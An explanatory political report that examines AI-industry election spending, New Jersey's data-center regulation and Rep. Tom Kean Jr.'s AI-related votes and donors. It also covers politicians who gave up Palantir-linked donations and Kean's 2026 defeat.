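Sherrill, a Democrat who campaigned on lowering energy costs, chose to regulate data centers instead of banning them. She announced a plan on May 27, 2026, and declared it fully in place on August 27, according to NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*. It has four parts:

- A law she signed in July puts large data centers in their own class of customers and makes them pay for the grid upgrades they need.
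- The reporting law covers their use of water and electricity.
- State guidance and model documents help towns negotiate with developers over matters such as noise and local investment.
- State guidance on labor standards covers wages on data center projects.

The July law, which bears most directly on bills, could stop New Jersey's utilities from charging households for new lines and equipment that a data center needs. But it cannot make data centers in Virginia pay for the capacity costs they add to bills in Summit. The governor's office said this law and its other energy measures would save customers more than $1 billion a year, but it did not publish a breakdown, according to The Jersey Vindicator. Sherrill also announced a $25 credit for every electricity customer, with another $150 for lower- and moderate-income families, according to the State of New Jersey. In the worked example,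 the $25 credit covers about two months of what data centers add to the bill.

Activists wanted her to go further. In May, 60 groups asked her to halt new data centers until the state had new rules. They cited a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in which 65% of respondents favored a ban on construction until there were new power plants. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on large data centers in July. Silverman thought a pause would do less in New Jersey because, unlike New York, it doesn't have its own grid.

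Sherrill preferred to let each town decide, according to Kahn's *Sherrill* (2026), a Politico report based on an interview with the governor. In September state lawmakers introduced a bill for a six-month pause on data centers larger than 10 megawatts. At the start of December Sherrill was still resisting a statewide moratorium.

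## What did AI companies' election money seek, and how did Kean vote?

AI companies, their executives and their investors put up roughly $200 million for the 2026 elections, so the marchers' figure was about right. Most of the money was meant to secure light regulation, but a smaller part went to a network, backed by Anthropic, that wanted stronger safeguards. Neither side is known to have spent money in NJ-7. Kean voted in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, as nearly every House Republican did, so his party affiliation explains the vote better than his donors do.

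### Where the $200 million came from

Three networks of political committees account for most of the money.

| Network | Known money | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $100 million to $125 million | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national set of AI rules |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
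| Public First | At least $15 million, plus $20 million for a linked nonprofit | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |

These sums add up to between $180 million and $225 million, and donors had given or promised nearly all of it before the march. The lower total uses Leading the Future's starting fund of about $100 million, which Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The higher total uses the group's own figure for 2025, which included pledges. The $65 million for Meta is planned spending that The New York Times reported in February 2026. No final total for Meta has come to light.

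*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be used on elections. Reuters put one such donation at $20 million, which is the hardest sum to classify because of that condition. Amodei separately gave $1 million to the Public First network. If the restricted money is excluded, the marchers' claim of "more than $200 million" is true only on the higher estimate for Leading the Future.

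"AI companies" is also an imprecise name for the donors, some of whom are individuals. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, helped launch Leading the Future, according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026). Meta is the clearest example of a company paying for election work itself.

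Much less of the money went to congressional races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. That fits with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which estimates that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. The earlier projection that Leading the Future alone would spend $200 million was far too high. The group finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

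### A divided industry

Leading the Future wanted Congress to pass a single national AI law that would override state laws, which is called preemption. Supporters argue that a small company cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, and that AI products cross state lines. Opponents reply that Congress has passed few AI rules, so blocking state laws first could leave almost none in place. A strict national law could protect people better than differing state laws, but Leading the Future wanted a less restrictive one.

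Public First was founded a few months later to counter it. In July 2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The Summit organizers named Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI together when they complained about data centers. Grouping them was reasonable because all three companies need a great deal of computing power, but it describes their politics less well. A marcher who wanted stricter AI laws would have agreed more with the network Anthropic backed than with the one the Brockmans backed.

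Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. That may be partly true, but it wouldn't make the rules bad. People who object to any company money in elections might also see little difference between the networks.

### What the money achieved

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. Bores had quit Palantir over its ICE contracts and later co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

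Bores finished second in June, which Leading the Future could count as a win. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so another supporter of AI regulation would probably enter Congress.

Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Nearly half, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, as Stan reported.

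Competitive races are a better test of the groups' influence than an overall win rate, since candidates in safe seats usually win with or without their help. The available count combines AI with crypto, which spent more. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the two industries' super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. No similar tally was found for Meta's committees, which focused on state politicians.

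These defeats do not prove that AI money hurt the candidates. Democrats did well across the country, and many of the Republicans would have lost anyway.

### Did AI groups spend in NJ-7?

Neither Leading the Future nor Public First appears to have spent on the race between Kean and Bennett. Meta's committees had little reason to, because they were working on state elections.

The networks' spending elsewhere makes this plausible. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records and race ratings. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. Supporting a candidate in a swing district where activists were already campaigning against AI donors could easily have backfired.

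Rep. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whose Palantir-linked donations had drawn Make the Road's attention, did receive super PAC support. White's *Election results* lists $512,385 for him in the neighboring 5th District, where forecasters considered his seat safe. The total combines crypto and AI groups and does not show how much came from each.

### The money behind Kean's outside ads

AI executives did put money into a super PAC that helped Kean, but they gave it to President Trump's political operation. The money passed through several hands:

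1. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in September 2025, according to the Brennan Center.
2. MAGA Inc. gave about $61.5 million to a newer group, Safety & Affordability PAC, according to Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*.
3. Safety & Affordability PAC committed roughly $3.3 million to NJ-7 to help Kean, according to Save Jersey's *The cavalry arrives* (2026).

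MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million by October 14, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC*. Its largest donor, the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, gave $35 million. The Brockmans gave about 5.6% of the total. The same share of $3.3 million is about $184,000, which is 26 times Thiel's $7,000. The $184,000 is only an illustration, because nobody can trace individual dollars through a common account.

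Kean may not have received the full benefit of the $3.3 million. By October 13, super PACs aligned with Trump and with House Republican leaders had decided to cancel all their remaining ads for him, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *GOP super PACs cut off support for Rep. Tom Kean Jr* (2026). MAGA Inc. sent $36.5 million to Safety & Affordability PAC after that date, so those transfers probably didn't help him. MAGA Inc. itself spent only about $39,000 against Bennett.

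The Brockmans probably weren't thinking of Kean. Greg Brockman said his political activity reflected support for policies that "advance American innovation" and praised the Trump administration's "growth-focused mindset" on technology, according to KEYT. Sam Altman and others in the AI industry gave millions more to the super PAC and Trump's inauguration fund, according to the Brennan Center.

Trump has said of MAGA Inc.'s funds, "This is my money that I control." The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that works for stricter enforcement of election law, quoted him in a complaint to the FEC, arguing that a federal officeholder may not control a super PAC. If Trump did decide where the money went, Kean had more reason to be grateful to him than to the Brockmans. Kean's gratitude to Trump could still help AI companies, because Trump also wanted to override state AI laws and signed an executive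 order against them in December 2025.

Other MAGA Inc. donors had business before the administration. Crosby and Sims (2026) reported in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* that federal regulators intervened in a lawsuit on Crypto.com's side 25 days after its parent company gave $5 million. Crosby and Sims acknowledged that such timing does not prove the donation caused the decision.

Elon Musk helped Kean more directly than Thiel did, and was a much stronger example of an AI executive whose money had helped him. Musk spent over $1 million supporting Kean's reelection in 2024, when he already ran the AI company xAI. *The most expensive congressional race in NJ history* (Hayes, 2026) reports that Musk sent $90,000 to each of eight Republican campaigns, including Kean's, in September 2026. That is far above the legal limit for one candidate, so most of it presumably went through a joint fundraising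 committee, and Kean may not have been able to spend all of it. The $90,000 came after the march, but Musk's 2024 spending was already public.

### Kean's vote to block state AI laws

The most important AI provision Kean voted on was a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which he sat, wrote it. The ban would have exempted some laws, including those that make AI easier to deploy. It was meant to stop laws like New York's RAISE Act, which became law later in 2025.

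The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill, and moved through Congress quickly:

1. In mid-May 2025 the committee approved its part of the bill by 30 votes to 24. Every Republican member, including Kean, voted for it and every Democrat voted against it.
2. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Kean voted for it.
3. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the AI provision.
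4. On July 3 the House passed the Senate's version, without the ban, by 218 votes to 214. Kean voted for that too.

The vote on May 22 was so close that Kean could have defeated the bill by himself. He and a small group of other Republicans from high-tax states had used their leverage to push for a higher limit on deducting state and local taxes, which the House bill raised from $10,000 to $40,000. That increase mattered a great deal to homeowners in NJ-7. No sign has emerged that Kean tried to remove the AI provision.

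This vote doesn't clearly show what Kean thought about AI, because the bill was more than 1,000 pages long and also covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had. Kean had less reason to be unaware of the provision, because his committee had written it.

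Later in 2025, Republican leaders considered reviving preemption by adding it to the annual defense bill, but they dropped the idea, so Kean never had to vote on it there. There is no known later vote by him on preemption. He also missed four months of votes in the spring of 2026.

### The AI bills he sponsored

Kean introduced at least two AI bills. The AI Labeling Act of 2023 would have required companies that make generative AI to label the text, images and other content their systems produce, and to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot. The LIFT AI Act, which he introduced with Rep. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, would have funded materials for teaching schoolchildren about AI.

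The labeling bill is better evidence than the education bill against the charge that Kean would "look the other way". It would have placed a new duty on companies such as Google and OpenAI, and he introduced it before the donations described earlier. The education bill contained no difficult requirements for AI companies, which generally welcome more people learning to use their products.

Kean also did not vote against the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 in April 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them. Because support was nearly unanimous, the vote is weak evidence of any member's independence.

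The bills and votes are consistent with a preference for modest national rules over state ones. Kean's position on preemption was close to what Leading the Future wanted. The labeling bill went further than a politician simply following the industry's wishes would have gone, but it never became law. If the ten-year ban had passed, New Jersey could not have made up for that with a similar law of its own.

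### The charge about tax breaks

Bennett also accused Kean of supporting tax breaks for data centers. Bennett was most likely referring to the same budget law, which lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Servers and much of a data center's cooling equipment qualify.

A company that buys $100 million of servers can therefore deduct all $100 million at once, which cuts its tax bill for the year by up to $21 million at the 21% corporate rate. Under the ordinary schedule, it would spread the deduction over about six tax years. The total deduction is the same either way, so the company mainly gains by paying tax later, a bit like getting an interest-free loan from the government. This is worth a lot to a company that buys billions of dollars of servers every year.

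Farmers buying tractors and dentists buying X-ray machines can also use the deduction, which Congress did not write specifically for data centers. The 2017 tax law had a similar rule before it began to phase out. Bennett's charge fairly describes one effect of Kean's vote, but it would mislead voters if they took it to mean that he had backed a special subsidy, like the $250 million credit that New Jersey awarded to CoreWeave.

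### Do donations buy access?

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get meetings that other people don't. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal political group, which asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill it wanted members to cosponsor. Everyone who would attend was a campaign donor. Emails to a randomly chosen group of offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while emails to the rest described them only as "local constituents".

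When the email mentioned donations, 12.5% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when it did not. Each office received one version of the email at random, so the difference is good evidence that the word "donors" made offices more likely to offer these meetings.

High-level meetings were rare in both groups, about eight among the offices told of donors and three among the rest, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The emails did not include the size of the donations. The study did not show that the meetings changed anyone's vote.

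There is other evidence that companies give to be heard. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Powell and Grimmer found that business PACs gave less to members of Congress after they lost their committee seats because their party had lost an election. Those members had not chosen to leave, so it is easier to separate the effect of the seat from that of their own interests. The finding is consistent with Kean's case, in which companies with business before his committee kept donating while he was in the hospital.

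A donation may therefore have made it somewhat easier for Google's or Amazon's lobbyists to see Kean or his senior staff. But Thiel, who co-founded a large defense contractor, could probably get a meeting with most members of Congress without giving them anything. There is no known record of Kean meeting with Thiel or any AI company.

The marchers still had reason to worry about access, since Kean held no in-person town halls for his other constituents.

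### Do donations buy votes?

The evidence that contributions change votes is much weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. In the paper's own analysis, a member's party, personal views and voters explained almost all of how the member voted.

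The main difficulty in this research is telling whether donations change votes. A PAC that wants lower taxes gives to politicians who already want them, so donations and votes would be correlated even if the money changed nothing. Studies that don't account for this will overstate the effect of donations.

The review also raises a simpler objection, that most PACs give much less than the law allows even though government decisions can be worth billions of dollars to a company. Google's PAC gave Kean $2,000 in June 2025, when it could have given $5,000 each for the primary and general elections. If a few thousand dollars could buy a vote on state AI laws, Google would probably have given more.

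Kean's vote in May 2025 looks like an ordinary party vote. Of the 220 House Republicans, 215 (about 98%) voted for the bill, two voted against it, one voted "present" and two did not vote. Information about his donors would have added almost nothing to a prediction based on his party alone.

Gottheimer received Palantir-linked donations but voted against the bill, as did every other House Democrat. The dates also make it unlikely that donors simply bought votes. The donations from Google, Amazon and SpaceX came after the House vote, though Thiel's probably came before it. A company could still donate afterward as a reward, or to keep a friendly member in office.

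### What the voting studies can miss

Donors can influence a bill long before the final vote. By May 22, Kean had to accept or reject a huge package that already included the ban on state AI laws. Technology companies had been lobbying for national rules, and the leaders who assembled the bill depended on large donors to keep their majority. Comparing members' votes would not reveal any influence on those leaders, because nearly all Republicans voted the same way.

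McKay (2020), in *Buying Amendments?*, found signs of influence at this earlier stage by comparing lobbyists' requests on the 2009 health care bill with the amendments senators offered in committee. Senators were more likely to offer amendments matching a group's requests when its lobbyists had given them money. This correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it concerns detailed work that the public rarely sees.

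Kean's committee seat put him closer to this work than most members were. The marchers could reasonably have asked who proposed the AI provision to the committee and whether Kean or his staff discussed it with lobbyists. The answers would be better evidence of influence than the size of Thiel's gift.

The 2003 review also predates super PACs, which can influence politicians without giving them anything. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that raised a large fund and spent it against candidates who opposed the industry. A member of Congress who sees a group spend $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI regulation may decide to stay quiet on the subject, an effect that would not appear in donation records.

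Kean held one of the most competitive seats in the country, so AI companies' election money could in principle have influenced him. But he voted on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before Leading the Future existed.

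## Have other politicians given up Palantir money?

Between December 2025 and September 2026, at least 18 politicians, all Democrats, refunded Palantir-linked donations, gave the money to charity or promised to take no more. The Summit marchers were asking Kean, a Republican, to do something fairly common among Democrats, but no Republican is known to have given up money from Palantir or Thiel.

### What giving up a donation means

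A campaign must refund only contributions it cannot legally keep, such as those over the limit or from a foreign national, as a former FEC lawyer explained in Campaign Legal Center's *So You Changed Your Mind About a Political Donation*. A treasurer with doubts about a contribution has 10 days to return or deposit it, and 30 days to confirm that it is legal or refund it, according to the FEC's *Handling a questionable contribution*. Thiel's gift was legal, so Kean could keep it.

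A politician who wants to give up lawful money has three main options. For Thiel's $7,000, they would have worked like this:

| Choice | Kean's campaign | Thiel |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the donor | Loses $7,000 | Gets $7,000 back |
| Give an equal sum to charity | Loses $7,000 | Gets nothing back |
| Refuse future gifts | Keeps the $7,000 | Cannot give to Kean again |

Thiel had already given Kean's campaign the maximum for the cycle, so refusing future gifts would have cost Kean nothing in 2026. Donating the money to charity makes the most sense for people who object to the donor, since Thiel could give a refunded $7,000 to another candidate. The marchers nevertheless asked Kean to return it, whereas Make the Road had wanted Rep. Josh Gottheimer to give his Palantir money away.

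A campaign can make the charitable gift years later, even if it has spent the original donation, because the gift can come from any money the campaign has. The FEC allows such gifts as long as the candidate does not personally benefit.

### Who has done it

Most of the names come from *Purge Palantir*, a running list by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization in the coalition of the same name. The list includes 17 politicians, and Colorado news reports add Rep. Brittany Pettersen. The sums below also draw on The Appeal's *ICE-Cold Cash*, an investigation of donations from ICE contractors, and on National Nurses United's *Registered nurses applaud Rep. Ro Khanna donating $49K in Palantir contributions* (2026).

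| Choice | Politicians |
|---|---|
| Gave money to charity or promised to | Pat Ryan (over $93,000), Jason Crow (about $60,000), John Hickenlooper (about $50,000), Ro Khanna ($49,000), Raja Krishnamoorthi ($29,300), Ruben Gallego ($17,500), Ritchie Torres ($6,600), Brittany Pettersen ($1,500), Suhas Subramanyam (about $1,500), Greg Stanton ($500), Veronica Escobar ($500), Sara Jacobs (sum unknown) |
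| Refunded money | Mallory McMorrow ($4,750), Mike Levin (about $4,300), Seth Moulton and Matt Maasdam (sums unknown) |
| Only promised to refuse future gifts | Chris Coons, Martin Heinrich |

The known sums total roughly $315,000. That is less than 5% of the nearly $7 million in donations since 2006 that the coalition's tracker, the Palantir Payroll, covered in February 2026, and well under half of Thiel's single check to Grow the Majority.

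The coalition's standard pledge is to refuse money from Palantir, its PAC and its "C-suite" executives. Thiel is a board member, not an executive, so Kean could have signed the pledge and kept the $7,000. The Summit marchers were therefore extending a campaign about the company's staff to a donor its rules do not clearly cover. Their demand was still reasonable, since Thiel has a much larger stake in Palantir than most of the employees whose donations other politicians gave up. The tracker listed no New Jersey Republicans as of February, according to Janoski.

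### The Colorado Democrats

The tracker went online in January 2026. It showed that Representative Crow had received $59,700 and Senator Hickenlooper $51,507, the fourth and fifth largest totals among Democrats in Congress. Much of the money came from senior people at Palantir, then based in Denver, including its chief executive, Alex Karp.

About two dozen people had protested the donations outside Crow's town hall in May 2025, Westword reported. He and Hickenlooper did not announce that they would give the money away until a reporter asked them about it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). They promised it to Colorado groups that help immigrants. Hickenlooper's campaign said he was acting "in response to ICE's escalating violence".

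Both men had already stopped taking Palantir money in March 2025, according to their spokesmen, who linked the decision to the company's new contract for ImmigrationOS. FEC records show no later gifts. The reporter's questions therefore changed only what they did with old donations, some from as early as 2020.

Pettersen did not respond to The Colorado Sun but said later that week that she would give her $1,500 to a nonprofit, according to The Gazette's *Hickenlooper, Crow plan to donate campaign cash from Palantir execs* (2026). Rep. Diana DeGette, who had received $833, did not respond to either newspaper. The state Democratic Party said it would take no more money from Karp but had already "raised and spent" his $3,300. This is a weak excuse because Crow and Hickenlooper were replacing money their campaigns had probably spent years earlier.

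It is unclear which charities received the Colorado money, or whether all of it has been paid.

### Chris Coons

Coons, a Delaware senator, is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees defense spending. Palantir executives had given a total of $27,500 to his campaign and to the Blue Hen Federal PAC, which he uses to support other Democrats, according to *Coons quietly pledges end to Palantir campaign funds after criticism* (Sanchez, 2026). Karp gave $17,000 of that, with $7,000 going to the campaign and $10,000 to the PAC.

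Members of Indivisible Highlands and Beyond, a local activist group, noticed Coons on the tracker in April 2026 and complained to him privately. In July he wrote to them that his reelection campaign "shall not accept or solicit" contributions from Palantir, its PAC or its top executives. He had three opponents in the September 15 primary. The promise became public on August 25, less than two weeks after the Summit march.

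It required Coons to give up very little, because Karp had already given the campaign the maximum for the cycle and the part of the letter that Sanchez quoted does not mention the Blue Hen PAC. When Sanchez asked whether Coons would return or donate the $27,500, his office declined to say, and there is no sign that he has given up any of it.

Deb Travers, a leader of the group, said its members wanted the statement because they did not want their delegation accepting money from "companies hurting our immigrant neighbors". By that standard they succeeded, but Coons did much less than Crow or Hickenlooper to give up the money.

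### Josh Gottheimer

Gottheimer's $13,600 was a closer local precedent for the Summit demand. The FEC records Janoski cited include $3,300 from Karp in July 2024 and three gifts between 2019 and 2024, totaling $5,300, from Mehdi Alhassani, Palantir's head of government affairs. The article does not itemize the other $5,000.

Make the Road first announced its March 2 protest for Gottheimer's office, then planned it for the municipal building in Fair Lawn. The group wanted him to give the money away and publicly refuse any more. Janoski received no response from representatives of Gottheimer or of four politicians who had received smaller sums: Sen. Andy Kim, Sen. Cory Booker, Rep. Donald Norcross and Gov. Mikie Sherrill. In April, advocates were still pressing Gottheimer and Kean over donations, according to a summary in Ground News' *NJ Immigrant Groups Call for State to Divest From Palantir*.

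Gottheimer has made no known announcement since then. None of the other four New Jersey Democrats appears to have given up the money either, so Kean would have been the first politician in the state known to do so.

### Has any Republican done it?

Republicans in Congress have had less of this money to give back. Over the 2022, 2024 and 2026 election cycles, Palantir executives gave about $880,000 to 67 Democratic members and about $420,000 to 48 Republicans, according to The Appeal. Sanchez reports that the company and its top officials favored Republicans by three to one. These figures can both be right because The Appeal counted only committees controlled by sitting members of Congress, which leaves out Trump and super PACs. Trump alone has received more than $2 million. Purge Palantir found that employees gave more to Republicans than to Democrats in 2024, for the first time since 2010.

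The difference in donations does not explain the difference in refunds. Sixteen of the 18 Democrats were members of Congress, about a quarter of the 67 in The Appeal's count. If Republicans had acted at the same rate, about a dozen would have given up the money. A March news roundup by the Privacy Research Group at New York University mentions Republicans among the lawmakers who had "quietly cut ties" with Palantir but does not name any.

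Sen. Susan Collins of Maine is the best-documented case of a Republican being asked to give up Palantir money. In March 2026, members of a nurses' union gathered outside her Portland office and urged her to donate the money to groups helping immigrants. The Sun Journal (2026) reported that Palantir executives had given more than $110,000 to support her, but nearly all of it went to a super PAC that she does not control. One of the nurses acknowledged that Collins could not give that money away, but said she could make a statement and use her own campaign's funds.

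Collins's campaign called the event a "political stunt" and pointed out that Gallego and Heinrich, two Democrats backing one of her possible opponents, had also taken Palantir money. The complaint was fair at the time, but by September Gallego had said he had given away $17,500, and Heinrich had promised to refuse future gifts. There is no sign that Collins did either.

Republicans do return other embarrassing donations. In July 2026, Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, who held a competitive seat in Pennsylvania, returned money from a donor convicted of fraud after news reports that Trump had pardoned the man (Kalra, 2026, *Rep. Ryan Mackenzie returns donation from pardoned Republican megadonor*). That shows a vulnerable Republican could refund a party donor and survive the embarrassment of admitting a problem. But Mackenzie could treat the donor's conviction as one man's misconduct, while Kean, by returning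 Palantir money, would have been criticizing a company for helping carry out Trump's deportation policy, a few months after Trump endorsed him.

Some Republicans have objected to Palantir on privacy grounds. Rep. Warren Davidson of Ohio told Semafor that combining so much data on individuals was "dangerous" and that he hoped to turn it off. Kean could have returned Thiel's money on the same grounds, without attacking immigration enforcement.

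### Why Democrats gave way

Competitive primaries help to explain these decisions. Krishnamoorthi, Moulton and McMorrow were all seeking Senate nominations, and rivals could easily attack them over a donation from a company that works for ICE.

Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman, gave away a contribution from Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, in December 2025. On a Monday that month, the Chicago Sun-Times reported that he had taken more than $90,000 from prominent Trump supporters, including Sankar. The same day, supporters of a rival, Juliana Stratton, drafted a letter asking him to return or donate money from ICE contractors. By Wednesday he had given Sankar's $29,300 to immigrant rights groups, according to the Daily Herald's *Krishnamoorthi donates campaign cash from Trump adviser Shyam Sankar*. That was about 0.1% of the $24 million he had raised.

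Giving up the money did not end the attacks on Krishnamoorthi. In *Democrats Are Folding to the Anti-ICE, Anti-Military Mob*, an opinion piece for the conservative site RedState, former Trump administration official Fleitz (2026) noted that an ad still accused Krishnamoorthi of being too close to Palantir, and that he lost the primary. Fleitz concluded that activists punish politicians even when they comply. The case suggests that a refund made under pressure may not undo the damage from the original donation, but it does not show that Krishnamoorthi would have done better by keeping the money.

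Primaries do not explain every case, since Gallego and Heinrich had both won new six-year terms in 2024. Anger at ICE had spread well beyond contested races, especially after the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. The tracker appeared the same month, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the killings, but it did make old donations easy to find. Escobar, a Texas congresswoman and critic of Trump's deportations, said she had not known about a $500 gift from 2021 until The Appeal told her.

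Some Democrats did not give up Palantir money. Rep. Adam Smith of Washington, who had received more from Palantir donors than any other Democrat in Congress, said he opposed unlawful surveillance and that "accepting legal, transparent campaign contributions changes none of that". His position is consistent, and it has some support because the evidence that donations change votes is weak.

### Did it change Palantir's contracts or anyone's vote?

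No federal contract is known to have changed because a politician gave up a donation. In February 2026, DHS signed its agreement to buy up to $1 billion of Palantir software, and Ryan, Crow, Hickenlooper and Khanna renounced the company's money that same month. In an interview with Constanze and Vorkul, *Palantir is really toxic*, two Purge Palantir organizers acknowledged that there was "not a lot of room" to affect federal business under Trump.

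They answer the objection that refunds are only symbolic by arguing that public refusals make Palantir a liability, and they want politicians, companies and foreign governments to hesitate before dealing with it. Decisions by some of Palantir's customers outside the federal government give this argument some support. New York City's public hospitals said in March that they would not renew their contract, and the Australian bank Westpac said in November that it would end its own, both after pressure from activists, according to AFSC. But those campaigns were about contracts, and there is no evidence that American politicians' refunds influenced them. In another case on AFSC's list, London's mayor blocked a £50 million police contract over a breach of procurement rules.

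Democratic Reps. Julie Johnson and Jonathan Jackson sold their Palantir shares after the investments drew public attention, and Rep. Tom Suozzi sold between $15,001 and $50,000 of the stock after NOTUS asked about it.

Palantir responded by hiring more Democrats. Its new lobbyists included a former Democratic senator and a former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, according to *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026). Cristina Antelo, another new lobbyist, told NOTUS that people in Washington had been reading "a kind of half story" about the company. The hiring suggests Palantir took its problem with Democrats seriously. The company spent more than $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly 20 times the total that politicians are known to have given up.

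Politicians who have sworn off Palantir's money can also benefit from donations by its lobbyists. *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's House candidates, was still taking millions from lobbyists who worked for Palantir. Those lobbyists usually have many clients, so this was not simply Palantir's money, but a candidate's pledge does not stop the committee from taking it.

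No politician is known to have changed a vote, either. Most of those who gave up the money were already critics of ICE. Coons had co-written a bill to curb abuse in detention centers, and Crow had been pushing for unannounced inspections. Rep. Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts would not say whether he would give up about $22,000 from Palantir executives, but his spokesperson said he had also repeatedly voted against giving ICE "a blank check".

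## Did the march and the canvass affect the election?

The Summit march and the canvass its organizers promised almost certainly did not decide the election. Rebecca Bennett beat Kean by more than 56,000 votes on November 3, 2026. It is unclear how many voters the organizers reached, but even 100,000 conversations would probably have changed only a small fraction of the votes Kean needed. Reporters mostly attributed his defeat to his absence, his stock trades and his support for Trump, in a year when the whole state swung toward the Democrats.

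### The result

In the latest available count, Bennett received 194,292 votes (57.6%) and Kean received 137,903 (40.9%), a margin of 56,389 votes, or 16.7 percentage points. A third candidate, Seamus Patrick O'Toole, received 5,269. These figures may differ slightly from the official results, which the state had posted by December 2, according to the New Jersey Division of Elections' *2026 Election Information and Results*.

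Kean had won by 5.4 points in 2024. The last midterm, in 2022, is a better comparison for vote totals because many more people vote in presidential years. Kean received about 21,000 fewer votes than in 2022, while Bennett received nearly 44,000 more than Tom Malinowski, the Democrat Kean beat that year.

Bennett will be only the second Democrat to represent the district since 1980 (Hayes and Yi, 2026, *Rebecca Bennett flips NJ Republican House seat for Democrats*).

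### How reporters explained it

CBS News' *GOP Rep. Tom Kean Jr. ousted in New Jersey reelection bid* (2026) opened with Kean's months away from Congress. In *Rebecca Bennett ousts Rep. Tom Kean Jr. in 7th District*, Salant (2026) suggested that Kean's silence about the reason for his absence did more damage than the illness. Salant compared him with Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had been more open about his own treatment for depression.

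Bennett's campaign raised the absence in June, before Kean revealed his diagnosis. Rebecca Bennett for Congress' *Rebecca Bennett Wins NJ-07 Democratic Primary* (2026) listed it alongside his stock trading as a reason he was vulnerable. In the general election she avoided attacking him over it, according to Hayes and Yi, and concentrated on:

- his stock trades
- corporate donations to his campaign
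- his lack of engagement over a White House plan for an ICE detention center in the district
- his support for Trump's agenda.

The first two were also among the marchers' complaints, and the third was close to their complaint about ICE. But Bennett had good reasons to use all of them without prompting from the marchers. Gothamist had reported on Kean's trades two weeks before the march, and Kean had used the same issue against Malinowski.

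Salant also described the midterm as a referendum on Trump. Kean had supported the president's tax and spending law, opposed efforts to make Trump seek congressional approval for the war with Iran, and backed a bill that independent studies found would make it harder to register and vote. Kean presented himself as a moderate, but according to a progressive group's scorecard that Hayes and Yi cited, he voted with Trump 100% of the time.

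### Who spent more

Bennett raised $8.1 million through October 14, compared with Kean's $6.1 million, according to Salant. The House Democrats' main super PAC spent $3.1 million to help her, and its Republican counterpart spent $2.1 million to help Kean. VoteVets, a PAC that supports Democratic veterans, spent another $1 million to help Bennett.

Hayes and Yi, by contrast, reported that Kean and the Republicans had an $18 million war chest in the closing weeks and outspent Democrats on broadcast and digital advertising by roughly 3 to 1. The $18 million is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The $2.1 million from the House Republicans' super PAC, the $3.3 million that a Trump-aligned super PAC committed to the race, and everything Kean raised during the whole cycle add up to only about $11.5 million. The $18 million may include advertising that Republican groups reserved and then canceled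 in October, when they gave up on Kean.

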